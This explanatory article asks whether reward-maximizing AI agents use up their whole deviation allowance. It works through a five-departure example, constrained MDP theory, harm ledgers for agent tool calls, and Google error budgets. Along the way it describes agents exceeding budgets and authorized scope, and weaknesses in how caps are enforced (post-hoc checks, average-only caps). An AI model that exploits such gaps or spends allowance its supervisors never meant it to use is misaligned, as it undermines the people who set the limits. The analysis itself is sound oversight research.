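# Whether optimizing agents use up all the deviation they are allowed

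## What a deviation allowance is

A deviation allowance is the total amount by which an AI agent may depart from an approved plan. An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that takes a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. Someone approves a plan, such as one for a business trip or a software migration, and accepts in advance that the agent will do some things the plan did not list, up to a limit. The limit may be measured in dollars, files changed or estimated harm.

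A goal-directed agent might use only as much of its deviation allowance as a job requires, or it might use the whole allowance on every job because each further deviation slightly increases its reward.

### Why allow any departure

A rule against all deviation, though the simplest, fails on ordinary work because people write plans before they know what the work will turn up. If a hotel is full or a file is missing, an agent under this rule has to stop and ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, calls confirmation at every step impractical. It also warns that users who must confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything, so that the confirmations no longer protect anyone.

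The same difficulty appears in more abstract work on AI safety. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) explores how to make even a very powerful AI safe by keeping its effect on the world small, whatever its goal. The first challenge is to define "low impact". The second is to allow enough impact for the AI to do useful work, and for this the paper proposes, among other things, "targeted loopholes" for particular large effects that people want. Loopholes work for effects the designers can name beforehand but not for surprises, which is a good reason to state an allowance as an amount rather than as a list of exceptions.

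The *executor* is the agent that carries out the approved plan. A *departure* is one act that deviates from the plan or causes a side effect, and the *deviation allowance* is the total amount of departure, in some unit, that the executor may use in one task. *Slack* is whatever part of the allowance remains at the end. A *cap* is a hard upper limit on deviation, and deviation below the cap does not reduce the executor's reward. A *charge*, also called a penalty, reduces the executor's reward for every unit of deviation, including the first. A *maximizer* is an agent that picks the permitted option with the highest expected reward. The maximizer is an idealization, and how closely trained AI agents resemble it is an empirical question.

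### The "budget of impact"

In AI safety, the idea goes back at least to 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and no designer will think of everything. According to the paper, an objective about one aspect of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an agent optimizing it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

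One of their suggested remedies is to discourage "change to the environment". A single sentence offers two versions of this, which are to give the agent a preference for ways of reaching its goal with minimal side effects, or to give it a limited "budget" of impact. The preference discourages every unit of impact, whereas the budget leaves the agent indifferent again to any impact below the cap. If an executor has 10 units to use and is rewarded only for the task, it has no more reason to spare the vase than the original robot had, provided that breaking the vase fits within the 10.

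Amodei and colleagues mention the budget in half a sentence and spend the rest of the passage on the prior problem of how to measure impact. If impact is the distance between the present state of the world and its state at the start, the agent would resist every change, including natural changes and those that other people make. A better measure compares the present state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had stayed passive. But passivity is hard to define, since an agent that suddenly goes limp while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. They therefore suggest starting from a policy that people already know to be safe, if not very good, and improving on it.

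An approved plan can play roughly that role. Someone has reviewed and accepted it, so it gives a fixed point from which to measure departures. But it doesn't determine how many units a given departure should count as, and every cap has the same problem.

### Five departures

Suppose an executor can finish its task by following the plan exactly, but five possible departures from it would each save some time. The executor can make each departure at most once, in full or not at all, and the total time saved is the sum of the savings from each.

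| Departure | Minutes saved | Units of deviation | Minutes saved per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| C | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| E | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The cap is 10 units, and the reward is the number of minutes saved. A maximizer takes A, B, C and D, which use 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10 units and save 60 + 40 + 15 + 4 = 119 minutes. It leaves out E, which would bring the total to 14 units. No other selection within the cap saves as many minutes.

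An executor that stopped after C would have saved 115 minutes and finished with 3 units of slack. D uses those 3 units to save 4 more minutes, whereas A and B together used 4 units to save 100. The maximizer still takes D, because D saves time and the maximizer's objective doesn't penalize deviation below the cap.

People can disagree about whether an executor will use up its allowance when the task doesn't require it, and about whether using it up is bad. The executor in the example does use it up, but the numbers are handpicked, and the general claim about maximizers needs a proof with conditions attached. As for whether this is bad, whoever set the cap at 10 declared 10 units acceptable, so anyone who objects to the tenth unit needs to give a reason. Someone who set the cap with surprises in mind might have one, because departure D was expected and leaves the executor no allowance for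 a real surprise that comes later.

### Caps in current agent systems

Researchers now build caps of this kind into the software around AI agents. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that sits between an agent and its tools and inspects each tool call before it runs. The layer estimates the probability that the call is wrong and, on a scale from 0 to 1, how bad the consequences would be if it were. It multiplies the two to get the call's expected harm. It then chooses how to handle the call, such as by running it directly, verifying it, trying it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment) or asking a human to approve it.

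The cap comes from an optional ledger, which keeps a running total of the expected harm of all calls that ran directly. When the next call would push the total over the budget, the ledger blocks direct execution and escalates the call to a stricter treatment. Suppose the budget is 0.08 and the total is 0.07. A call with a 10 percent chance of error and a consequence of 0.2 has an expected harm of 0.02, which would bring the total to 0.09, so it can't run directly. A call with an expected harm of 0.01 can, because it would bring the total to exactly 0.08.

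The ledger did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' own simulation, and they leave it switched off by default. They compared versions of the system using equal amounts of compute, over 20 repetitions of 6,000 task runs with 20 actions each. The share of runs with at least one seriously harmful failure was 7.02 percent without the ledger and 11.82 percent with it. They suggest this is because a full ledger escalates low-risk actions late in a run. Since all versions used the same amount of compute, scrutinizing those actions left less scrutiny for others. The ledger did reduce the share of actions that went to a human for approval, from 8.7 to 4.3 percent.

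The simulation bears only partly on the five departures. It assumes how well each treatment works, which limits what it can show about real deployments. Its agents also draw their actions from fixed probability distributions, so the ledger filled up because calls kept arriving, not because any agent was trying to make the most of the room. But the simulation does show one way a used-up allowance can do damage without a maximizer. The room goes to whichever calls arrive first, so later ones get worse treatment than their risk deserves.

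*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) applies a cap to a whole fleet of agents. In its main example, a company that tolerates $250,000 of exposure over a trading day has fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. When a supplier's price jumps, all fifty have reason to buy at once, and every order is within its own limit. The paper proposes that trusted software outside the agents estimate how much of each order's value the company could not recover and add that amount to a shared balance. The software denies or escalates any order that would take the balance over the budget. In simulations, the fleet exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs with only the individual limits, by a factor of 2.4 on average, but never exceeded it with the shared balance.

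Users of commercial assistants can, at least on paper, agree on an allowance directly with the agent. OpenAI requires a "mutually understood scope of autonomy" between user and assistant, which defines, among other things, acceptable side effects, such as time or money spent and data or access required. In one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant proposes a total budget of $4,000 for a trip to London and asks the user to confirm before it books. The assistant must then keep strictly to the scope, even if going outside it seems to be in the user's interest, and must ask if it needs more. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date this principle to September 12, 2025, and the notes on later revisions, the latest from August 18, 2026, mention no change to it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that it also expects agents to fill in details on their own while controlling real-world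 side effects.

The London trip has the same structure as the five departures. If $2,600 would pay for a perfectly good trip, an executor whose reward was the traveller's comfort could spend the other $1,400 on better seats and a larger room without leaving its scope. OpenAI has a rule against using up an allowance this way. Even within the agreed scope, the assistant should minimize side effects, which include direct expenditures, and keep each action proportionate to the objective. This rule describes intended behavior, however, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect it.

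### Using up an allowance and exceeding it

The executor that took A, B, C and D used up its allowance but did not exceed it. If it had also taken E, it would have exceeded the cap by 4 units. People arguing about agents and budgets can easily confuse using up an allowance with exceeding it, but the software distinguishes the two. The ledgers of Zhang and colleagues and of Mohammadi and Bindschaedler intervene only when the next action would bring the total above the limit, so a total exactly at the limit is allowed. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a similar test in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*. They subtract the safety costs so far from a budget shared by all the steps of a task, then check whether the next step fits into what remains, using an estimate that gives most weight to the worst outcomes. Their process continues until the work ends or the budget runs out.

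These totals are recorded amounts, and actual harm can be higher or lower. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler deliberately record a pessimistic loss for each order, 52 percent of its value, whereas the average loss in their simulation is 25 percent. When their ledger was full, real exposure was therefore only about 0.48 times what the company tolerated. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the ledger entry was lower than the true expected harm on 54 percent of the steps that ran directly. Realized harm from direct execution was 10 percent over a budget of 0.04 and 2 percent over a budget of 0.08. An executor can therefore stay within its cap and still do more harm than anyone approved, which is one practical reason to care about the last 3 units.

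Overruns often come from how a limit is enforced rather than from an agent's pursuit of reward. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 incidents in which agents built on language models went over a budget. It also tests LiteLLM, a gateway that sits between an agent and a model provider and enforces a spending limit. LiteLLM records the cost of a call only after the call returns, and then rejects the next one. On average, spending exceeded the limit by the cost of the call that crossed it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found the same weakness in a circuit breaker that halts the fleet once losses reach the tolerated level. Losses ended at 1.03 times that level when the breaker observed them instantly, and at 2.2 times when the observations lagged. Checking before each action instead of after it would fix both problems, but it would not change the maximizer's choice of D.

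The 2026 reports of AI agents that left their authorized scope are also about limits that agents crossed. They are serious evidence that some limits do not hold, but they don't show how much of an allowance an agent uses when the limit does hold, since an agent might break a rule about network access and leave most of its spending budget alone. The executor in the five-departure example does the opposite. It never breaks a rule, and an alarm set to go off above 10 units would never sound.

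## When a reward maximizer spends its whole allowance

The executor in the five-departure example finished on exactly 10 units partly because 2, 2, 3 and 3 happen to add up to 10. With other numbers, it might have stopped short of its cap. The best reason to expect executors to use up their allowances routinely is a theorem about reward maximizers that doesn't depend on such a coincidence.

The theorem concerns a *constrained Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical model in research on safe reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act and rewarding good results. In the model, the executor moves through states, which describe the situation in the task, and picks an action in each one. The current state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. Each action brings a reward and a cost. For a deviation allowance, the cost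 is the number of units of deviation the action uses.

A *policy* assigns a probability to each available action in each state. If R(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average, and C(π) is its average total cost, the executor's problem is to

maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cap. Both totals are averages over many runs of the same task, because chance affects how a run goes. A single run may therefore cost more than d, provided that other runs cost less.

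### Why the best policy sits at the cap

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that every policy that earns the most reward under a cap d has a cost of exactly d. This holds if there are finitely many states and actions, at least one policy fits under the cap, and every policy that would earn the most reward without a cap has a cost above d. Under these conditions, a maximizer uses its whole allowance on average. Fan and colleagues describe the property as well known, and complain that standard training methods make no use of it.

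The proof works by mixing two policies. For any policy, one can list how often it produces each pair of a state and an action. The policy's average reward and average cost are both weighted sums of the entries in this list. So if an executor follows one policy with probability 1 − w and another with probability w, its average reward and cost lie between those of the two policies, in the same proportion. Some single policy also produces the mixed list, which means that the mixture is itself one of the policies open to the maximizer. (Fan and colleagues give later rewards and costs slightly less weight than earlier ones, which makes no difference to the argument.)

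Now suppose that P is a best policy under the cap and that it costs less than d. Let Q be a policy that would be best without a cap. By assumption, Q costs more than d. Q must also earn more reward than P, since otherwise P would be a best policy without a cap, and the theorem assumes that no such policy fits. Let the executor follow Q with a small probability w and P the rest of the time. Its average reward goes up for any w above zero. Its average cost goes up too, but it stays within the cap as long as

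w ≤ (d − C(P)) / (C(Q) − C(P)).

The right-hand side is positive because P deviates less than the cap allows and Q deviates more than P. Some mixture of the two therefore stays within the cap and gets more reward than P, so P is not the best policy.

The five departures give a numerical example. Suppose the cap is 9 units. P takes A, B and C, which use 7 units and save 115 minutes. Q takes all five, which use 14 units and save 120 minutes. The executor can follow Q with a probability of up to (9 − 7) / (14 − 7) = 2/7, and P otherwise. At 2/7, it uses an average of 9 units and saves an average of 116.4 minutes, more than the 115 from P alone. Other mixtures save even more time, but one is enough for the proof.

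The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the executor would deviate by more than the cap allows if there were no cap, and this assumption is easy to satisfy. One departure with a tiny benefit is enough. E saves only one minute and uses 4 units, but it makes a cap of 13 units a *binding cap*, meaning one that keeps the executor from something it would otherwise do. On the London trip, an executor rewarded for the traveller's comfort could easily find uses for more than $4,000.

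The word "every" in the assumption also matters. If E saved no time, taking A, B, C and D would be one of several equally good policies without a cap. Under a cap of 12, a maximizer could then stop at 10 units or add E in half its runs and average 12. It would have no reason to prefer either, and the theorem doesn't determine which it would choose.

Another gap between the theorem and trained agents is that the theorem covers all policies, whereas training adjusts the parameters of one particular system, usually a neural network. Fan and colleagues show that the result still holds if the system can represent a policy as good as the best one. Even then, training can get stuck at a policy that is far from the best but that no small adjustment improves. The theorem establishes where an ideal maximizer ends up, but we need experiments to find out how closely trained agents approach that point.

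Fan and colleagues prove a result about small adjustments to a policy with slack. If the adjustment that raises the policy's cost fastest also raises its reward, and the slack is small enough, the executor can use a fraction of the slack to increase the reward while staying under the cap. The gain is roughly proportional to the slack used. If that adjustment doesn't raise the reward, using slack this way gains nothing, and they state that not every policy with slack is losing reward.

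Their training method is designed to remove slack. Each update has one part that raises reward while leaving cost roughly unchanged, and another that moves the average cost toward the cap, d, lowering it when it is above the cap and raising it when it is below. One of their three measures of success is how close the average cost comes to the cap. On a simulated navigation task, their method came closer than two rivals and earned more reward.

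Under Fan and colleagues' assumptions, the cost converges to d whether or not the extra cost earns any reward, which is slightly more than reward maximization requires. If the best policy without a cap already cost less than d, and useless departures could make up the difference, the method could train an executor to use allowance that brings it no reward. Fan and colleagues guard against this by claiming an optimum only when the end point is also a local maximum of reward under the cap. Still, if a designer applied the method to a deviation allowance, the method itself would push the executor to use all of it.

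### What one more unit is worth

The *shadow price* of an allowance is the extra reward the executor would gain from one more unit of it. The term comes from economics, and the lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explain it with the example of a firm that makes several goods from limited raw materials. The shadow price of a material is what the firm would pay for one more unit, which should equal the extra profit from that unit.

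Suppose the cap in the five-departure example applies to the average over many runs. The executor uses its first 2 units on A, where each unit is worth 30 minutes. After that, each unit is worth 20 minutes between 2 and 4, 5 minutes between 4 and 7, 1.33 minutes between 7 and 10, and 0.25 minutes between 10 and 14. Units above 14 are worth nothing.

The shadow price falls as the cap rises, and this is true in general for caps on the average. *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) uses an earlier proof that the best attainable reward is a concave function of the constraint level, meaning that each additional unit adds no more reward than the one before it. For the same reason, a shadow price predicts only the effect of small changes, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes. At a cap of 3 units,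 the shadow price is 20 minutes per unit, but raising the cap by 4 units saves only 35 more minutes, not 80, because the later units go to C.

The shadow price of a limit is the rate at which the best achievable reward would rise if the limit were loosened slightly. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe derive a rule called complementary slackness, which holds for most problems in which mixtures of permitted options are also permitted. Under this rule, if the best solution leaves part of a limit unused, the shadow price of that limit is zero. A maximizer with a cap on its average deviation therefore leaves part of its allowance unused only when a little more would be worth nothing to it.

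A reward maximizer uses its whole allowance whenever more deviation would increase its reward, however slightly. At a cap of 13 units, one more unit would save 15 seconds, and the maximizer still averages 13 units. So an executor's use of its whole allowance is poor evidence that it needed the allowance. The amount of time one more unit would save is much better evidence. A supervisor who knew that it was 15 seconds could cut the cap from 13 to 10 and lose only 45 seconds of saved time.

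An executor can also use the penalty to decide on each action separately. In *CLAUSE*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a system of three cooperating agents that collect linked facts from a database so that a language model can answer a question. Each question has limits on the number of changes to the collection, the number of steps and the amount of text. Training produces a penalty for each of these limits. The agent that edits the collection scores each possible change, subtracts the penalty for it, and makes the change only if the result is positive and some budget remains.

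In the five-departure example, with an average cap of 9 units, the threshold for taking a departure is 1.33 minutes saved per unit. The executor takes A, B and C, which save more than that, and skips E, which saves less. D saves exactly 1.33 minutes per unit, so the executor is indifferent to taking it in any single run and can take it just often enough to bring the average up to the cap.

### A cap on the average and a cap on each run

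To average 9 units, the executor takes A, B and C in every run and adds D in two runs out of three. It uses 7 units without D and 10 with it, so the average is (7 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 9. It saves 117.7 minutes on average, the most that any policy averaging 9 units can save.

According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the best policy under a cap on average cost in general makes a fixed choice in every state except one, where it picks between two actions at random. When the cap binds, the odds of picking each action must make the average cost equal the limit.

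Most people who approve a plan with a limit of 9 units would be surprised to learn that two runs in three use 10. Applying the cap to each run separately prevents this. The executor's best option within 9 units is then A, B and C, which saves 115 minutes and leaves 2 units unused. The table compares the two kinds of cap.

| Cap | Best set if the cap applies to each run | Units used | Slack | Minutes saved | Minutes saved on average if the cap applies to the average |
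|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 2 | 1 | 60 | 80 |
| 6 | A, B | 4 | 2 | 100 | 110 |
| 9 | A, B, C | 7 | 2 | 115 | 117.7 |
| 10 | A, B, C, D | 10 | 0 | 119 | 119 |
| 13 | A, B, C, D | 10 | 3 | 119 | 119.75 |
| 16 | A, B, C, D, E | 14 | 2 | 120 | 120 |

The executor with a cap on its average deviation uses the full amount whenever the cap is below 14. The executor with a cap on each run does so only when some set of departures adds up to exactly the cap.

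In the example, a cap on the average lets a run go over by a single unit, but the excess can be much larger. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. The mean is 10, well within a cap of 25, yet one run in ten reaches four times the cap. They found a similar pattern in a real policy, trained with a standard algorithm called CPO on a simulated navigation task with the same cap. Its mean cost was 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. Across three navigation tasks and five algorithms, the worst tenth of runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the cap. However, every policy in that comparison except the CPO one also exceeded the cap on average, so those figures reflect training that failed to meet the cap as well as the weakness of capping an average.

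Engineers can write the stricter cap into the model by requiring that the total cost of a run stay within the limit with probability 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this version alongside the usual one. Zhang and colleagues' ledger enforces a cap of this kind on recorded amounts. The boundary theorem doesn't cover such caps, because its proof works only if the executor can mix a policy under the cap with one over it, and a cap on each run forbids the runs that go over.

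But a maximizer can use up this kind of cap too. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, compare the two caps in a very small example. At each step an executor can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. With a cap of 5 units on every run, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so it does exactly 5 units of damage every time.

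Under an average cap of 5, the executor's policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. It averages 5 units of damage, but individual runs vary widely. The probability of 5/6 implies that about 17 percent of runs end with no damage, a third end with more than 5 units, and 13 percent end with more than 10. An executor that went left five times and then stopped would earn the same average reward under the same cap, so a reward maximizer has no reason to prefer one policy over the other.

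Castellano and colleagues prove that under a per-run cap, a policy that looks only at the current state of the task can't always do as well as possible. In their example, going left leads back to the same state, so the executor can know when to stop only by counting the damage so far. Letting the executor observe its remaining allowance solves the problem. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the intuition that an agent that doesn't know its running total must either play too safe or risk breaking the limit. A good executor therefore needs to know how much allowance it has left, which also lets it plan how to use up the rest.

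Training the executor with an average cap well below the real limit, as a shortcut to per-run safety, can produce policies arbitrarily worse than the best policy that respects the real limit, according to the same paper. Without the lower cap, policies that are optimal on average can exceed a per-run limit by any amount. Which of two actions is better can also depend on whether the cap applies to each run or to the average. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives an example with a budget of 0.5, in which one action always uses 0.5 and another uses a varying amount that averages 0.5. If the run has to stop once it exceeds the budget, the fixed action is better, but a method built for average caps settles on the variable one.

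### When a maximizer leaves slack

The clearest exception is a cap larger than the executor has any use for. In the example, this is any cap above 14 units. With a cap of 20, the executor takes all five departures that save it time and leaves 6 units unused. With a cap of exactly 14, it uses the whole allowance, but a higher cap wouldn't change what it does.

Whether real tasks are like this depends on the reward. An agent that migrates software and earns its reward only if the tests pass gains nothing from further changes once the tests are certain to pass. But if the agent is only 99 percent sure, one more backup copy or configuration change might raise that to 99.1 percent, and a maximizer will make the change if it fits under the cap. Even a task with a clear end can therefore offer many deviations that are each worth a little, and the agent will leave part of the cap unused only if the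 cap exceeds their combined size.

Slack can also remain when an executor can't take part of a departure, such as half of D. The executor then faces a knapsack problem, in which it must choose items to pack, given their values and sizes, without exceeding the bag's capacity. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* makes the same comparison for policies that make no random choices. The best selection may not fill the bag. In the table, a cap of 13 on each run leaves 3 units unused because E needs 4.

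This can explain only a limited amount of slack. The maximizer would add any worthwhile departure that was no larger than the slack and could simply be added to the rest, so the slack is always smaller than the smallest worthwhile departure it left out. An agent that spends a budget in steps of a few cents will end within a few cents of its cap, as long as it gains from spending. An agent whose departures are all large may leave a good deal of its allowance unused.

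Because pieces must be taken whole, the value of extra allowance also changes in jumps. If each run is capped at 7 units, the executor gains nothing from a cap of 8 or 9, but gains 4 minutes from a cap of 10, which makes room for D. If a cap of 2 units falls to 1.9, the executor loses A and all 60 minutes with it. For these caps, slack alone doesn't prove that the executor would have no use for more allowance.

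### Leaving a margin for error

So far the executor has known exactly how much deviation each departure will use, but in practice it has to predict this. A repair that should touch three files may turn out to touch five. If going over the cap would reduce its reward, perhaps because a supervisor would cancel the whole task, a maximizer will plan to use less than the cap to leave room for departures that use more than predicted.

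Suppose that the executor can choose any planned amount of deviation, and that the actual amount follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) around the plan. Suppose also that it may exceed 10 units in at most 1 percent of runs. In a normal distribution, 1 percent of outcomes lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, where the standard deviation measures the typical size of the error. The highest permissible plan is therefore

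10 − 2.33 × (standard deviation).

The executor plans to use 7.67 units when the standard deviation is 1 unit and 9.53 units when it is 0.2.

The average slack falls from 2.33 units to 0.47 only because the executor predicts better. The cap, the reward and the tolerance for overruns stay the same. The less accurate executor finishes at about 7.7 units because it needs a wider margin for error, so its slack is not evidence that a more capable successor would show restraint. Both executors overrun in exactly 1 percent of runs, which is the most they are allowed, so both use up the allowance that binds.

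Replacing the 1 percent limit with a penalty gives similar results. Suppose each planned unit of deviation saves 1.33 minutes, any overrun adds a 100-minute penalty, and the executor can't go far enough past the cap to make up for that penalty. The executor then raises its planned deviation until the time saved by a little more equals the increase in the expected penalty. The resulting plan is 7.39 units if the standard deviation is 1, and 9.37 if it is 0.2.

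Executors can also shrink their margins by watching the running total. Suppose the deviation comes in four equal parts with independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard deviation of the total is 1. An executor that fixes its whole plan at the start has to aim for 7.67 units. If it can see the total after three parts and adjust the last part freely, only the error in the last part matters, and it can aim for 10 − 2.33 × 0.5 = 8.84 units. A display of the remaining budget, which a designer might add as a safety feature, therefore helps the executor get closer to the limit.

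If software blocks any action that would exceed the cap, the executor can't overrun, at least according to the software's figures. The only penalty for an unlucky run is then whatever the executor loses by being stopped. It has little reason to keep any margin if that loss is small because the remaining work is optional, but a strong reason if a block would leave a migration half finished.

### Saving the allowance for later

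In many tasks the executor doesn't see all its opportunities at once, so it has to decide whether to take a departure now or keep the allowance for something better. This can make a maximizer look restrained for most of a run.

In one example, an executor has one unit of allowance and three steps in which to use it. At each step it sees one opportunity, which it must take or lose. The gain is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on earlier gains. We can find the executor's best policy by working backward from the last step.

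The third step is the last, so the executor accepts whatever gain it sees, which is 0.5 on average. At the second step, it can expect 0.5 from waiting, so it accepts only a gain above 0.5.

The threshold for the first step is the expected value of reaching the second step with the unit unspent. Half the time the second gain is above 0.5, and it then averages 0.75. The other half of the time the executor waits and gets 0.5 on average. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625, so the executor accepts a gain at the first step only if it exceeds 0.625.

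The three thresholds are 0.625, 0.5 and 0. Each is the unit's shadow price at that step, meaning the value the executor gives up by using the unit then. The last threshold is zero because a unit left unused at the end is worth nothing. The executor therefore always uses its unit, even if the only opportunity at the third step is worth 0.001. It still has the unit at the third step in 31 percent of runs (0.625 × 0.5), and in a tenth of those it uses the unit for a gain below 0.1.

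With more steps, the executor is choosier at the start but no more restrained at the end. Given ten steps, it starts with a threshold of 0.85 and turns down most of what it sees early on, but it still accepts anything at the tenth step. A supervisor who checked halfway through could easily find the whole allowance unspent, even though the executor intends to use it. Government departments face a similar incentive when their unspent money lapses at the end of the year.

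The executor is certain to use its unit only if every opportunity is worth something. Suppose that the gains range from −1 to 1, so that half of the possible departures would hurt the task. At the third step the executor now accepts only gains above 0, and the same reasoning gives thresholds of 0.25 at the second step and 0.39 at the first. In about 22 percent of runs, it turns down all three opportunities and finishes with its unit unused. More steps would lower that figure, because the executor would have more chances to see a gain worth taking.

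A reward-maximizing executor that expects surprises will sometimes save allowance for them instead of spending what it has left on departure D. Suppose it has taken A, B and C under a cap of 10 and has 3 units left. D is available only now and would save 4 minutes. A surprise, such as a missing file, may come up later, and the 3 units would then save 30 minutes. If the chance of a surprise is 20 percent, keeping the units saves 6 minutes on average, so the executor skips D. If the chance is 10 percent, keeping them saves 3 minutes on average, so it takes D.

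The size of this reserve depends on what the executor's reward counts. The supervisor might also lose an afternoon of work because of a missing file, and the reward doesn't count that loss. If the chance of a missing file is 10 percent, the supervisor might then want the executor to keep the 3 units, but the executor would still take D. If D stays available until the end, though, the executor loses nothing by waiting. It can keep the 3 units until the danger of a surprise has passed, then use them to save 4 minutes.

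## The view that an allowance is there to be spent

If a cap of 10 units means that 10 units are acceptable, a supervisor whose executor stops at 7 gets less done and gains nothing in return. On this view, an executor that takes departure D to save 4 more minutes has done its job well, and a supervisor who dislikes the result should have set a lower cap.

Google has run online services on this principle for years, and its experience makes the best case for the view.

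### Error budgets at Google

Product developers at Google want to release new features quickly, but every release can break something, so the site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running, have a reason to resist. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, explains how the two groups settle this conflict with an *error budget*. They work from a target, such as being available 99.9 percent of the time, and treat the remaining 0.1 percent as a budget for failure. For that target, the budget allows 43.2 minutes of downtime every thirty days.

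Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, because a service that runs worldwide is almost never down everywhere at once. With a target of 99.99 percent, a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them.

While any error budget remains, developers can keep releasing, and if a lot remains, they can test less or release faster. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Calculus of Service Availability* that once the budget runs out, all changes to the service stop except urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the overrun. The freeze lasts until the budget recovers or a new period begins. Developers close to the limit therefore ask for more testing themselves, because they don't want to stall their next launch. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* states the principle most strongly, saying that a team would ideally spend its entire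 error budget on risks that let it launch faster.

Google has a good reason to consider unspent budget a waste. Someone whose smartphone works 99 percent of the time can't tell whether the service behind it is available 99.99 or 99.999 percent of the time, but each further step in reliability can cost a hundred times as much as the one before. In one of Google's examples, a service earns $1 million, and raising its availability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent would add only $900. Google therefore treats the availability target as "both a minimum and a maximum".

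This reasoning works only where the last of the allowed failures do almost no harm. A pacemaker that fails less often than its specification allows is not wasteful, and Treynor and colleagues name pacemakers and antilock brakes as exceptions.

### The Chubby outages

Unspent budget can even cause damage. Chubby is Google's lock service, which helps programs on different machines coordinate their use of shared resources. According to Marc Alvidrez, a Google engineer writing in the company's book, the worldwide version failed so rarely that the owners of other services began to build on it as if it would never fail. When it did fail, their services failed too, often in ways users could see.

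The reliability engineers decided to keep Chubby from exceeding its target by much. In any quarter when real failures had not used up the allowance, they took Chubby down on purpose. When someone made a service depend too heavily on Chubby, these outages soon exposed the problem. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the general advice "Don't overachieve", because users build on the performance they get, whatever the company has promised. Google Cloud says that some of its services have planned downtime for the same reason.

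Something similar could happen with an executor. If a migration agent never touches a configuration file, another team may start to rely on it staying the same, even though the agent's allowance permits changes. The first time the agent needs to change the file, the change will break the other team's work.

Still, the Chubby outages are weak support for having an executor use whatever allowance it has left. The engineers caused controlled outages to find bad dependencies, and only when real failures had not already used up the allowance. An executor that uses its last 3 units to save 4 minutes isn't looking for bad dependencies, and a supervisor who worries about over-reliance can schedule a drill.

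### Caps that assume full use

Using up an error budget is harmless largely because the people who set the target expect it. Google Cloud advises teams to set the target at the lowest reliability that users would accept. If developers then use up the budget, users still get service that the team has judged acceptable.

The same assumption matters when several parties share an allowance. Treynor and colleagues describe a service with an uptime target of 99.99 percent, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. It can't work without five other services, each allowed to be down 0.001 percent of the time. Together those five could take it down for 26 minutes, so its engineers count all 26 as used and plan for only 27 minutes of their own outages. If each of the five were allowed 0.01 percent, they could take it down for 263 minutes without any of them exceeding its limit. The service would then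 meet its target only if the others left most of their allowances unused.

People often set limits expecting most of the allowance to go unused. A manager who gives an employee a company card with a $5,000 limit may expect a normal monthly bill of $800 and want the rest available for emergencies. Similarly, a supervisor might cap deviation at 10 units per task and expect an average of 4. Over 100 tasks, the supervisor expects 400 units of deviation, but an executor that always uses its whole allowance produces 1,000. The supervisor can reasonably object, having accepted 10 units only as an occasional deviation.

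A cap may also be the most deviation a supervisor would tolerate, which can be more than the work justifies. Suppose each unit of deviation does as much harm as losing one minute. In the five-departure example, an executor that uses all 10 units saves 119 minutes, for a net gain of 109. Stopping after C uses 7 units and saves 115 minutes, for a net gain of 108, so leaving the other 3 units unused makes the supervisor a minute worse off. But if each unit does 2 minutes' worth of harm, using all 10 nets 99 minutes and stopping after C nets 101. In that case, a supervisor who expected the executor to use the full allowance would have set the cap at 7.

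Google itself recommends keeping part of the allowance in reserve, so that engineers have room to deal with chronic problems before users notice them. Alvidrez (2015) gives the example of a web application with a threshold of 99.9 percent for its users and 99.95 percent internally. If a team uses up its internal budget over 30 days, the application has been down for 21.6 minutes, half of what the users' threshold allows. The budget that developers can safely use up is therefore smaller than the one users know about.

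### Underpriced departures

A cap set on the assumption that it will be fully used can still fail if some units of the allowance do more harm than others. Google gives the example of an application that stores people's contacts. One fault stops profile pictures from loading, and another shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Both might produce the same number of errors, but the second does so much more harm that Google would consider it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers fixed it.

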